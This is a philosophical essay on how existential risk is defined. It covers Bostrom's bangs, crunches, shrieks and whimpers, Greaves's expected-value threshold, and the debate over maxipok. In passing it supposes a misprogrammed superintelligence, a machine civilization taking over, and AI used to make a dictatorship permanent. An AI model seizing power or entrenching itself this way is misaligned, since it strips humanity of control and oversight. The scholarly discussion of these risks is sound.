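# Existential risk without reference to species: when a successor to humanity counts as a catastrophe

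## The 2002 definition of existential risk and its four classes

The concept of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the bad outcome itself.

Existential risk covers more than human extinction, its most obvious example, although many people use the term as if it meant nothing else. A catastrophe in Bostrom's sense could leave billions of people alive if they had permanently lost the chance of something far better. The definition also refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*, so it includes humans and any intelligent beings that descend from them or that they make. This makes it species-neutral, meaning that it gives no weight to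 membership of the human species in itself. The end of the species would not have to be an existential catastrophe if descendants or machines replaced humans and built a splendid civilization, but it would be one if a powerful successor squandered the future, however clever that successor was. Telling these two kinds of successor apart is difficult and requires some of the concepts in the 2002 paper.

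### Where the paper came from

The paper began as a talk Bostrom gave in April 2001 at a small Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto, California. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the institute in 1986 to prepare the world for molecular nanotechnology (the construction of objects atom by atom). *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), a web notice from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists the talk's subtitle as "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on Foresight's website, Bostrom described the written version as a "beefed-up" form of what he had presented to a special-interest group there, and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper.

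On 12 May 2001 Bostrom announced a first version of the paper on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum where people discussed radical future technology. The abstract he posted that day refers to threats to "the potential of human civilization". The published abstract replaces this phrase with "the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life", which does not mention the human species. Bostrom does not explain the change, and it may have been only tidying.

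The finished paper appeared in March 2002 in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, according to Oxford University's catalogue entry. Bostrom was then in the philosophy department at Yale. He and the philosopher David Pearce had founded the journal in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*. That same year they also founded the World Transhumanist Association, which published the journal.

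Transhumanism is a loose movement whose members want to use technology to overcome biological limits, such as ageing, short memory, and a narrow range of moods and senses, and become posthuman. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) makes exploring posthuman ways of living the movement's core value. He repeats the 2002 definition of existential risk word for word and calls safety from such risks the project's "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement", reasoning that nobody can explore anything after going extinct or permanently losing the ability to develop.

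None of this counts against the definition, since an idea can be useful outside the group that produced it. But the setting helps explain why a list of catastrophes can include a future in which humans live on for ages, more or less as they are now, which would otherwise look odd. A transhumanist sees a lost opportunity in that future, while an opponent of human enhancement such as the bioethicist Leon Kass, whose worries about dehumanization Bostrom describes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, might well think the opportunity should not be taken.

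### Scope and intensity

Bostrom uses a grid to define existential risk. He sorts risks by scope (how large a group is in danger) and intensity (how badly the danger would affect each member). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. He gives an example for five of the six cells.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
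| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

A "terminal" risk either kills its targets or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. For a single person, Bostrom counts permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal, alongside death. For a people, he counts permanent enslavement alongside genocide. Someone serving life in prison may live another fifty years but has lost nearly everything they hoped to do. An existential risk is a terminal risk with global scope, where "global" means that it affects the whole of humankind and, Bostrom adds in parentheses, "our successors".

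Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade and then falls. He calls both extremely horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from them. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk either, though it would be terminal for the cities under attack. An all-out war between the United States and Russia does count as existential, because nobody can be sure that humanity or its civilization would survive.

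That last example depends on what Bostrom means by probability, which he adds to the grid as a third dimension. He means the best estimate anyone can make with the knowledge available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people who ran it could not yet rule that out.

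### The two halves of the definition

The definition reflects the two meanings of "terminal" by including two separate outcomes. Earth-originating intelligent life could be annihilated, or it could be curtailed, meaning that it survives but loses most of its prospects.

The second half of the definition covers only losses of potential that are both permanent and drastic. A global dark age that eventually lifts does not qualify, because the loss is not permanent. Bostrom classes threats to biodiversity as endurable risks, even though the extinction of a frog species is permanent, presumably because it would not take away a large part of what intelligent life could still achieve. He gives no figure for how large that part must be. What "potential" means and who gets to measure it are still disputed.

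Bostrom's language is looser than his definition. In the next sentence he describes an existential risk as one that imperils "humankind as a whole", and elsewhere he writes about the fate of "our species". This did little harm in 2002, because humans were the only Earth-originating intelligent life anyone had to worry about. But once a scenario includes a machine or a new kind of mind, "humankind" and "Earth-originating intelligent life" may no longer refer to the same thing, and the formal definition is the one to use.

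### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. He took their names from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. The classes are based on the idea of posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings that humans might one day become, with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. Two of the classes cover the ways humanity could fail to reach posthumanity, and the other two cover the ways it could reach posthumanity and still fail.

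A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that causes the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. For example, a terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads silently for months before it kills. Bostrom ranks the bangs roughly by probability, though he offers the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first of the eleven, and asteroid and comet impacts come tenth.

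In a crunch, human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity. Suppose civilization collapses after people have burned the coal and oil near the surface. The survivors farm, but their descendants never manage a second industrial revolution. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs.

In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". Bostrom's leading example is an uploaded mind that takes over the world and arranges it to suit itself. An upload is a mind transferred from a biological brain to a computer. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* describes a hypothetical procedure for this. The first step is to scan a particular brain in great detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. The second is to reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and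 combine this with computational models of the different types of neuron. The third is to run the result on a powerful computer. If the procedure worked, the original person's memory and personality would exist as software. Transhumanists disagree about whether the person would have survived the move. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom stipulates that a successful upload keeps the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness.

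Software is easier to improve than a brain, so an upload might make itself more intelligent, use that intelligence to improve itself further, and eventually become a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds human intellectual ability. Programmers might also build a superintelligence from scratch instead of from a human mind, in which case it would have whatever goals they had managed to give it.

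In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then changes, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or survive only in minuscule amounts. Competition could cause this without any single disaster, if beings who spend nothing on art, play or friendship keep outcompeting those who do. A civilization that flourished for billions of years and then slowly ran out of usable energy would have realized a good part of its potential, so Bostrom does not count its end as a whimper or any other kind of existential catastrophe.

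The classes sort outcomes, so a single cause can appear in more than one of them. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. A world government can likewise produce a crunch, if it halts technological progress before anyone becomes posthuman, or a shriek, if it rules a posthuman world intolerantly and allows only a small part of the good that world could contain.

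### What happens and what it is worth

An observer with no ethical views could usually recognize a bang or a crunch by checking whether any intelligent life is left and whether humans ever became posthuman. Recognizing a shriek or a whimper also requires a value judgment, because the definition of a shriek contains the word "desirable" and that of a whimper refers to the things we value. Bostrom concedes the point for shrieks: "Unless we know what is 'desirable', we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks." He adds that some scenarios would qualify on most reasonable interpretations.

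Bostrom also shows that the same history can count as a shriek or a triumph, depending on which posthuman worlds we consider desirable. Many people alive today very much want to avoid dying and to have the chance to become posthuman themselves. If a desirable posthuman world must contain as many of these people as possible, then even a perfectly smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died by then, unless life extension or the freezing of bodies saved them. Bostrom says that this "if" raises a deep problem about value that he will not try to resolve.

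Even the descriptive classes involve some value judgments. Bostrom admits that his definition of a bang assumes that being alive is no worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer was right that it would be better not to exist, then a humanity that recognized this and stopped having children would not have suffered an existential disaster. Crunches seem to depend on a similar assumption. Whether humans became posthuman is a factual question, but calling the failure to do so a catastrophe assumes that posthumanity was worth reaching.

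Still, the difference matters a good deal for successors. Two people could agree on every fact about a future run by machines and yet disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had taken place. They would be disagreeing about value, and more facts of the same sort would not settle it.

### The 25% figure

Bostrom describes a direct way to assess the probability of existential disaster, which is to estimate the chance of each failure, add these up, and subtract the total from one to get the chance of success. He also considers indirect evidence, such as the absence of visible alien civilizations, which might mean that civilizations tend to destroy themselves. He finds this evidence weak because the step that makes such civilizations rare could equally lie in our evolutionary past. His "subjective opinion" is that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be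 misguided", and he says the best estimate may be considerably higher.

The figure is a judgement from 2002. Bostrom shows no calculation and says he lacks the room to go into the details. It covers all four classes over all future time, so it includes the chance that humanity survives comfortably for a million years and never becomes posthuman.

That makes it hard to compare with later numbers. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reports that people who have studied the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and he cites an informal poll with a median of 19%. But the poll was about whether the human species would go extinct before 2100, while the 25% has no deadline and does not refer to a species, so the similarity between the numbers means very little.

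### Maxipok

Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He argues that the loss in such a disaster is so enormous that reducing the risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole.

Under maxipok, the best action is the one with the lowest total probability of a bang, a crunch, a shriek or a whimper. This can differ from the action that best prevents extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict world government would cut the chance of a bang from 20% to 10% but raise the chance of a crunch from 2% to 15%, because it might well outlaw new technology for ever. If the other two chances stayed the same, the chance of sudden extinction would halve, but the combined chance of a bang or a crunch would rise from 22% to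 25%, so the world government would be the wrong choice under maxipok.

Maxipok is a crude rule, and Bostrom calls it a prima facie suggestion without absolute validity. It treats all okay outcomes alike, whether tolerable or magnificent. It also treats all disasters alike, which is perhaps the more serious gap, since Bostrom says that a world shaped by one selfish upload could in the worst case be "worse than worthless". A decision-maker who went by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, would give up a great deal to replace such a world with an empty one, but maxipok gives no reason to prefer either. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom allows that an existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

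Maxipok differs from maximin, the older rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Some existential risks are beyond anyone's control, so the worst case is doom whatever we do. For example, a change in the vacuum of space that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could in principle reach us at any moment and destroy everything. Bostrom notes that under maximin we should therefore all start partying, because the rule favors whatever action would be best if doom were coming.

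### The classes of 2013

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom redrew the grid and replaced the four classes. Scope now extends over time, beyond "global" to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations. The worst severity he considers is "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic loss in quality of life. An existential risk is at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. By "humanity" he explicitly means Earth-originating intelligent life.

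The new classes replace posthumanity, which is a kind of being, with technological maturity, which is a level of capability. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang | A bang has to be relatively sudden; this extinction may be slow |
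| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch | Enhanced beings who stall short of maturity would stagnate without a crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right | Shriek | Also takes in whimpers that the initial set-up makes inevitable |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good | Whimper | Covers only whimpers that were not built in from the start |

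The division between description and value remains after the change, and Bostrom now makes it explicit. He writes that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination depend on a normative judgement, so the concept of existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion".

The 2013 classification changes the whimpers most, splitting Bostrom's two main examples from 2002 between different classes. Conquest by a hostile alien civilization goes under subsequent ruination. The slow erosion of values through evolutionary competition goes under flawed realization, in a subclass he calls ephemeral realization, where a mature civilization starts well but was set up in a way that makes decay inevitable. Separating them has a practical purpose. Once a civilization is mature and soundly set up, we can't influence what happens next, and Bostrom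 says that for practical purposes we need not worry about it. A decay that follows from the initial set-up is different, because people alive before maturity may still have some influence over that set-up.

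## How much of the future must be lost, and by whose standard

Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 definitions of existential risk both depend on a loss of potential, but he doesn't show how to measure that loss in either paper. This matters little if everyone dies, but much more if a successor takes over and does some worthwhile things with the future, though fewer than we might have hoped for.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves tries to make the idea exact in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023; published in *The Monist* in 2024). She observes that most writers on the subject have kept the word "potential". For example, Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Like Bostrom, Greaves uses "humanity" broadly enough to cover successors of the right kind.

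### Three readings of "potential"

Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible, in which case it can fall but never rise. Someone who skips a party may permanently lose the future in which they would have met the love of their life there. An existential catastrophe would be an event that closed off the best futures for everyone, leaving even the best remaining future far worse than the best one possible before.

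Greaves rejects this reading because of a case she calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian government takes over the whole world, and its technology makes it very likely to stay in power until humanity dies out, with only about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Since rebels could still win and build something wonderful, the best possible future is as good as before, and potential in this sense has not fallen drastically. Yet almost everyone would readily call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

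Even after human extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. If no future ever becomes strictly impossible, then potential never falls, whatever happens. Counting only realistic futures would require a probability cutoff, since "realistic" here can only mean "probable enough". Once probabilities matter, it makes more sense to use all of them.

That leads to the reading she accepts, on which potential is expected value. If the future is worth 100 when the rebels win and nothing when they don't, a 1% chance that they win gives it an expected value of 1. On this reading, nearly all the potential has been lost, and the remaining chance of escape rightly counts for little.

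Ord also considers a variant, in which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This fits one ordinary use of the word, as when we say that a gifted student who never studies still has potential. Greaves thinks it unsuitable here, because many existential catastrophes are catastrophic because we don't expect people to act well. For example, the dictator's subjects might be able to bring down the regime by all refusing to work on the same morning, but fear and mistrust will almost certainly stop them. Under this definition they have lost very little potential, because the best course of action would free them, even though their failure to cooperate is what makes the regime so dangerous.

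### The test and its threshold

Since potential, properly understood, comes to the same thing as expected value, Greaves would rather define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value directly. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

V is the value of a whole history of the world, and E[V] is its expected value given the available evidence. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The left-hand side is the loss that C would bring, and the bracket on the right is the loss that extinction would bring. The fraction α sets how large the first loss must be relative to the second. She suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept is vague in the same way.

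If the future has an expected value of 100 as things stand, and extinction a value of 0, three possible takeovers by a successor compare as follows.

| Expected value after the takeover | Loss | Catastrophe at 90%? | Catastrophe at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 70 | No | Yes |
| 110 | −10 (a gain) | No | No |

People are likely to argue most about the takeover that leaves 30. It loses most of the expected value but keeps a good deal, and nobody has a strong reason to set α on either side of it. If another takeover filled the world with suffering and left an expected value of −50, the loss would be 150, which is greater than the loss from extinction.

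The zero is chosen only for convenience. We could add 40 to every figure, perhaps to count value elsewhere in the universe that no human event affects, and both sides of the inequality would stay the same.

The starting figure of 100 does affect the answer, and can produce an odd result. Suppose people already thought the worst of the three takeovers 99% likely, and that the future would be worth 100 if it somehow failed to happen. The expected value of the future would be 5.95. The takeover would lower it to 5, a loss of only 16%. That falls short of both thresholds, so an event that was plainly a catastrophe before would no longer count as one. Greaves makes the general point that an outcome that is already nearly certain can't change expected value much when it happens. A pessimist who used her test would have to say that the catastrophe came earlier, with whatever made the takeover almost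 inevitable.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord discussed a very similar definition in 2015. As Greaves reports it, they defined an existential catastrophe by the loss of a large fraction of expected value. She adds "of the future of humanity" because there may be value elsewhere. If the universe is full of happy aliens we will never meet, the end of humanity might remove only a small fraction of all value, but it should still count as an existential catastrophe.

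The same two philosophers call the opposite kind of event an existential eucatastrophe. It raises expected value by at least roughly as much as the future was already worth. The takeover that leaves 110 improves the future too little to qualify, but one that left 200 would. The term also helps with the dictatorship. If the rebels win against the odds, Greaves suggests we describe the history as an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe, so their victory doesn't show that the takeover was harmless.

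Her preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. She adds this condition to exclude a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in torment and leave no descendants. By 2200 life has returned to normal. With enough victims, expected value would fall as much as in an extinction, yet the rest of the future would be unharmed. She admits that the case is unrealistic. Excluding it reserves the term for the dangers that worry people in practice, which would make the whole future worse.

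### Learning that something happened, or supposing that it does

One could instead judge an event by the value it actually destroys, without using probabilities. Greaves takes this option seriously, but it implies that helping someone across the road could turn out to be an existential catastrophe. Helping slightly changes who meets whom afterwards, and so who is born, and one of those people might set up a permanent world dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this implication a little strange rather than absurd. Nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship, and refusing to help might just as easily have led to one, so the possibility gives nobody a reason not to help. Still, it is more natural to judge the act by what anyone could have expected from it.

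If we do use probabilities, "E[V given C]" can mean either how good the future would look to someone who had learned that C happened, or how good a future C would bring about if it happened. The two usually agree, but they differ in a case Greaves calls *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship seizes the world and uses powerful AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. A resistance movement forms, and everyone else remains hopeful, which is reasonable given what they know, until they discover that the dictatorship is permanent.

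Suppose people living under a regime think there is a 10% chance that it is permanent, and that the future is worth 100 if it falls and 0 if it doesn't. They put the expected value of the future at 90. If they then discover that the regime is permanent, their estimate drops almost to 0. If we count drops in expected value that come from learning, the discovery itself is an existential catastrophe. That seems wrong, because the regime was just as permanent the day before anyone found out, and the catastrophe happened when it took power.

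We get a better answer by supposing that people find the evidence while holding fixed everything the finding couldn't affect. Finding evidence of permanent rule doesn't make the rule permanent, so the chance of permanent rule stays at 10% and the expected value stays at 90. In most of the situations we are then imagining, the evidence would be misleading. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging, and many of them use it in decision theory to separate actions that cause good results from actions that are only a sign of them.

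Greaves has only a weak preference here. Calling the discovery a catastrophe wouldn't lead anyone to waste money trying to prevent it, because they couldn't make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

Another difficulty is that supposing an event happened changes nothing if the evidence already includes it. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, then by the evidence of 2023 it seems not to have been a catastrophe at all. The natural repair is to use the evidence people had before it began. Another is to replace evidence with objective chances, of the kind President Kennedy had in mind when he put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". A dictatorship can have a high chance of lasting for ever whether or not anyone suspects it. But these chances depend on how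 we describe the world, and it isn't obvious whether psychology, economics or biology should supply the description. Greaves therefore leans towards evidence, and accepts that whether something counts as a catastrophe will then depend on who is judging and when.

### Whose values go into V

Probabilities are only half of what the test requires. Someone also has to decide how good each possible history would be.

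Totalists hold that the value of a history, as far as welfare goes, is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. This gives them a simple reason to think early extinction would be enormously bad, since it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Philosophers who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness have less reason to think so, as do people who think other animals would be better off without us. On a person-affecting view, which ties the value of an outcome to its effects on particular people, it is unclear how bad it would be if future generations never existed.

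The test fails for anyone who thinks extinction would be an improvement. Suppose the future has an expected value of −10 and extinction a value of 0. Extinction is then a loss of −10, and with α at 90%, the right-hand side is −9. Extinction doesn't count as a catastrophe, as such a person would want, but an event that changes nothing does, because a loss of 0 is greater than −9. Greaves acknowledges that because her definition measures events against extinction, it picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad, and that people who think otherwise will need a different standard. She expects that they will still want one, since most of them would presumably also regard permanent totalitarian rule as a catastrophe.

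Bostrom conceded in 2013 that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative, but he did not choose a theory of value to settle which outcomes qualify. He expected people to disagree about population ethics and about futures that involve deep changes to human nature. Still, he thought almost everyone would call it a hopeless waste of humanity's potential if a small population lived miserably in a ruined environment while great technological powers lay unused.

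For less obvious cases, Bostrom treats doubts about value like doubts about facts, such as those surrounding the first atomic test. Even if we knew exactly what was going to happen, we might reasonably judge that it could be terrible. Bostrom counts that as an existential risk, even if the outcome would in fact not be bad. He imagines a completely reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, there would still be one serious existential risk, that we might choose a dreadful future because it looked like the best one.

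A successor to humanity could present the same difficulty. Suppose an observer knows that a machine civilization is about to take over and knows everything it will do, but can't decide whether the lives of machines have any value. The future is worth 110 if they do and 5 if they don't. If the observer thinks the two views equally likely, the average is 57.5. That is a loss of 42.5%, which is below both thresholds, so the takeover would not seem to be a catastrophe. On Bostrom's approach, the observer faces an even chance of a catastrophe, which seems a better description. If the doubt were about the machines' plans, the observer could at least test a takeover with good plans and one with bad plans as separate events. Doubt about value leaves only one event to test, and the average hides the possibility that nearly everything of value is about to disappear.

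Bostrom also thinks there is great value in keeping our options open, because we may not yet be able to recognize or even imagine the best futures. The aim would be to reach a position from which our descendants could choose well. They would need better judgement than ours, more ability to cooperate and far more powerful technology, all gained without corrupting their values. By this standard, a ruler who permanently prevents everyone from looking for better ways to live is a threat, even when V is incomplete and nobody can say what they would have found. But we would still need value judgements to decide what counts as good judgement or corrupt values.

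Bostrom also changed his mind between the two papers about whether extinction has to be bad to count as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he required it to be bad. Voluntary extinction was an existential disaster only if Schopenhauer was wrong about existence, and Bostrom thought a collective suicide based on that mistake extremely unlikely. His 2013 definition counts any extinction before technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, even a benign one. This makes extinction much easier to classify, but it means that an existential catastrophe need not be bad. Greaves's test is closer to the 2002 paper on this point, because extinction passes only if V makes it worse than survival.

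### The case against maxipok

Whatever we put into V, a threshold discards information. With α at 50% and a baseline of 100, a takeover that leaves 49 is an existential catastrophe and one that leaves 51 is not, although the two are almost equally good. The takeover that leaves 51 is also classed with one that leaves 150. This matters because maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, uses this classification to determine what people should do.

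Nick Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but denied that this favours work on existential risk in particular, since many other actions might also affect that potential. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) develop this objection further in *Against Maxipok*. The research organisation Forethought published the full argument at the same time in a longer paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

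Their main example is a choice about bioweapons. In it, small terrorist groups can kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1% chance that this will happen within the century. A strong world government would reduce the chance to zero. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less varied, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at every future time. A 5% loss is nowhere near an existential catastrophe, so under maxipok the loss doesn't matter and the world government is the right choice.

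The arithmetic comes out the other way. *Beyond Existential Risk* contains a formula that divides the effect of an action x into two parts:

overall impact = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The subscript b marks the baseline, in which the decision-maker does nothing useful. On a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0 and an ordinary surviving future is worth 100, the world government raises P from 0.99 to 1 and lowers K from 100 to 95. The first part of the formula, existential impact, is then a gain of 1, and the second part, trajectory impact, is a loss of 5. The world is worse off by 4 overall, but someone following maxipok would have looked only at the gain of 1.

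Maxipok would still be a good guide if surviving futures hardly differed in value. Under this assumption, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, possible futures form one cluster near zero and another at some very high value, with little in between, and nothing we do can produce a future outside the clusters. In an earlier defence quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom similarly thought the concept of existential risk most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. He also suggested that many good enough civilizations would drift towards the best path over time.

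That drift is one reason to believe in Dichotomy. Perhaps any society decent enough to achieve 1% of what is possible will go on to achieve 90%, as it learns more about what is good. There is also an economic argument for this. People soon run out of selfish uses for money but not of moral ones, so as they become much richer, they may spend nearly everything on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people can be wrong about what is good and may cover the galaxy in temples to their god. And an immortal dictator might understand morality perfectly but not care about it, or refuse to hear any argument that could change his mind.

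Another possibility is that value has a low upper limit. If a hundred billion people were living in freedom and happiness on an unspoiled Earth, few of us would risk that world for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If hardly anything could be much better than that world, then most futures that go reasonably well are close to the best. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so some bad futures would be vastly worse than others, and making one of them less terrible could matter more than anything else. On this view, even a tiny chance of the worst futures might make human survival bad on average, so the view gives little support to maxipok.

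Or perhaps the best use of matter and energy is so much better than every other likely use that a future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence is thin. In one survey, over half of respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the second most intense. But the perceived strength of light or sound grows much more slowly than its physical strength, and pleasure may behave the same way. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic, and point out that different groups might end up with different parts of space. If only some of them put their share to the best use, the future could have any value from nearly nothing to nearly the maximum. A commenter under *Against Maxipok* drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if a vast number of groups divide up space, the differences between them will average out, and the total will be hard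 for anyone to influence except by preventing extinction before the division.

Even someone who thinks Dichotomy fairly likely should probably not rely on it. Combining a forecast that has two sharp peaks with others that don't generally leaves plenty of probability in the middle. The combined forecast could still be dichotomous if the stakes were far higher on the theories that support Dichotomy. But comparing stakes across rival theories of value requires a common scale, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

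All of this assumes that people today can make surviving futures better or worse in a lasting way. A defender of maxipok could deny this by arguing that the effects of every change short of a catastrophe eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi think it reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction, that some values and institutions will become permanent this century. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because software can copy itself exactly and check its goals against stored backups. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first may also keep it for good. The commenter under *Against Maxipok* who expected differences between groups to average out also doubted that such arrangements would last, because an AGI would keep learning about the world, and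 new evidence might change the meaning of the concepts in which its goals are expressed.

Another complaint in the comments there was that the target was too easy. Bostrom himself called Maxipok a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can give the wrong answer in one invented case and still work better than its rivals. MacAskill and Assadi replace it with a stricter claim, that in the most important decisions any action close to the best overall must also be nearly as close to the best at reducing existential risk. Showing that this claim is false doesn't show which other rule people should follow. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes working on "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These cover much more than existential risk, including the rights of digital minds and the division of space, but the proposal gives less guidance about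 what to do first.

Maxipok may not depend on the strict form of Dichotomy either. One commenter suggested a weaker form, in which most things that could permanently pull us away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Those events would be existential catastrophes even with α at 90%, and cases like the world government would be exceptions. This is a prediction, and neither side has much evidence for it. If it is right, a threshold misses few large losses. Otherwise it could miss many, such as when a successor leaves 60 units of value where another would have left 100. Anyone choosing between those two successors needs to know how much value each would leave, as well as whether either counts as a catastrophe.

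Another reply under *Against Maxipok* was that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent, or even on a procedure for choosing them. People with very different versions of V can still agree on which outcomes are worst, and that may be a better reason to keep a threshold than any mathematical one.

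## Humans who never advance, and humans who become another species

Nearly everyone would call the permanent enslavement of humanity a catastrophe, but people agree much less about a future in which humans live decent lives, much as they do now, until the sun grows too hot for them. Bostrom's 2002 definition counts this future as an existential catastrophe because these people never become posthuman, even though *Homo sapiens* lasts as long as the Earth is habitable. If humans instead changed so much that they could no longer have children with anyone alive today, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but the same definition would not necessarily count this as a catastrophe.

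### Ways of never becoming posthuman

The first case is a crunch, which Bostrom suggests could happen in several ways. In one, civilization collapses and the survivors can't recover because the easiest coal and oil are gone, although he notes that good records of our technology would help them.

A world government could also bring about a crunch. Bostrom imagines a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible. He gives a well-known example, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which most citizens are healthy and content, so a crunch doesn't have to be miserable. Many regions have struggled to build institutions that support growth, and progress has sometimes stopped or gone backwards for long periods, so even without a tyrant the whole world might settle into a stable pattern in which little changes.

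Bostrom uses the term "technological arrest" for the case where becoming posthuman proves too difficult. He also considers whether less intelligent people might have more children until humans evolve into a more fertile but less intelligent species. He largely dismisses this because IQ scores had been rising and natural selection would take far too long to matter. A faulty superintelligence that held humanity back forever would belong in this category only if it were too limited to count as posthuman itself; otherwise, the outcome would be a shriek.

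Bostrom argues that failing to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster, even though most of the greatest risks on his list come from our own inventions. His reason is that we have a chance of avoiding every kind of existential disaster only if we develop technology. This follows from how he defines the term, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that posthumanity is worth reaching, such as someone who would be happy with a million years of village life and wouldn't call it a disaster.

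Technological arrest is also hard to describe as a loss. If humans could never have become posthuman, they haven't lost the chance to do so. Unlike a dictator who bans research, a law of nature that was always there takes nothing away from people. On Greaves's view that potential is expected value, people who discovered how hard the task was might lower their estimate of the future, but the discovery wouldn't make the future any worse. Bostrom himself notes that we couldn't properly be said to cause technological arrest.

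### Why a comfortable plateau could count as a catastrophe

Permanent stagnation is the class in Bostrom's 2013 paper that is closest to a crunch. He divides it into collapse without recovery, a plateau below technological maturity, and a long cycle of collapse and recovery that eventually ends in extinction.

He expects that civilization would eventually recover from even a complete collapse unless something prevented it. A vital resource might be gone, the human gene pool might have degenerated irreversibly, or someone might have discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization, and that knowledge could not be erased. A plateau seems less likely while technology is changing so quickly, though a stable global regime could impose one.

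Repeated collapse requires an unusual cause, one that destroys civilization every time, even though each civilization may learn from the last, but never kills everyone. Suppose that in every cycle there is a 10% chance that humanity either reaches maturity or dies out. The chance that the cycle continues fifty times is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Bostrom makes the same general point about plateaus, which are less likely to last over longer periods. Humanity therefore probably won't stay exactly where it is for a billion years, but the scenario is still a good test of the definition.

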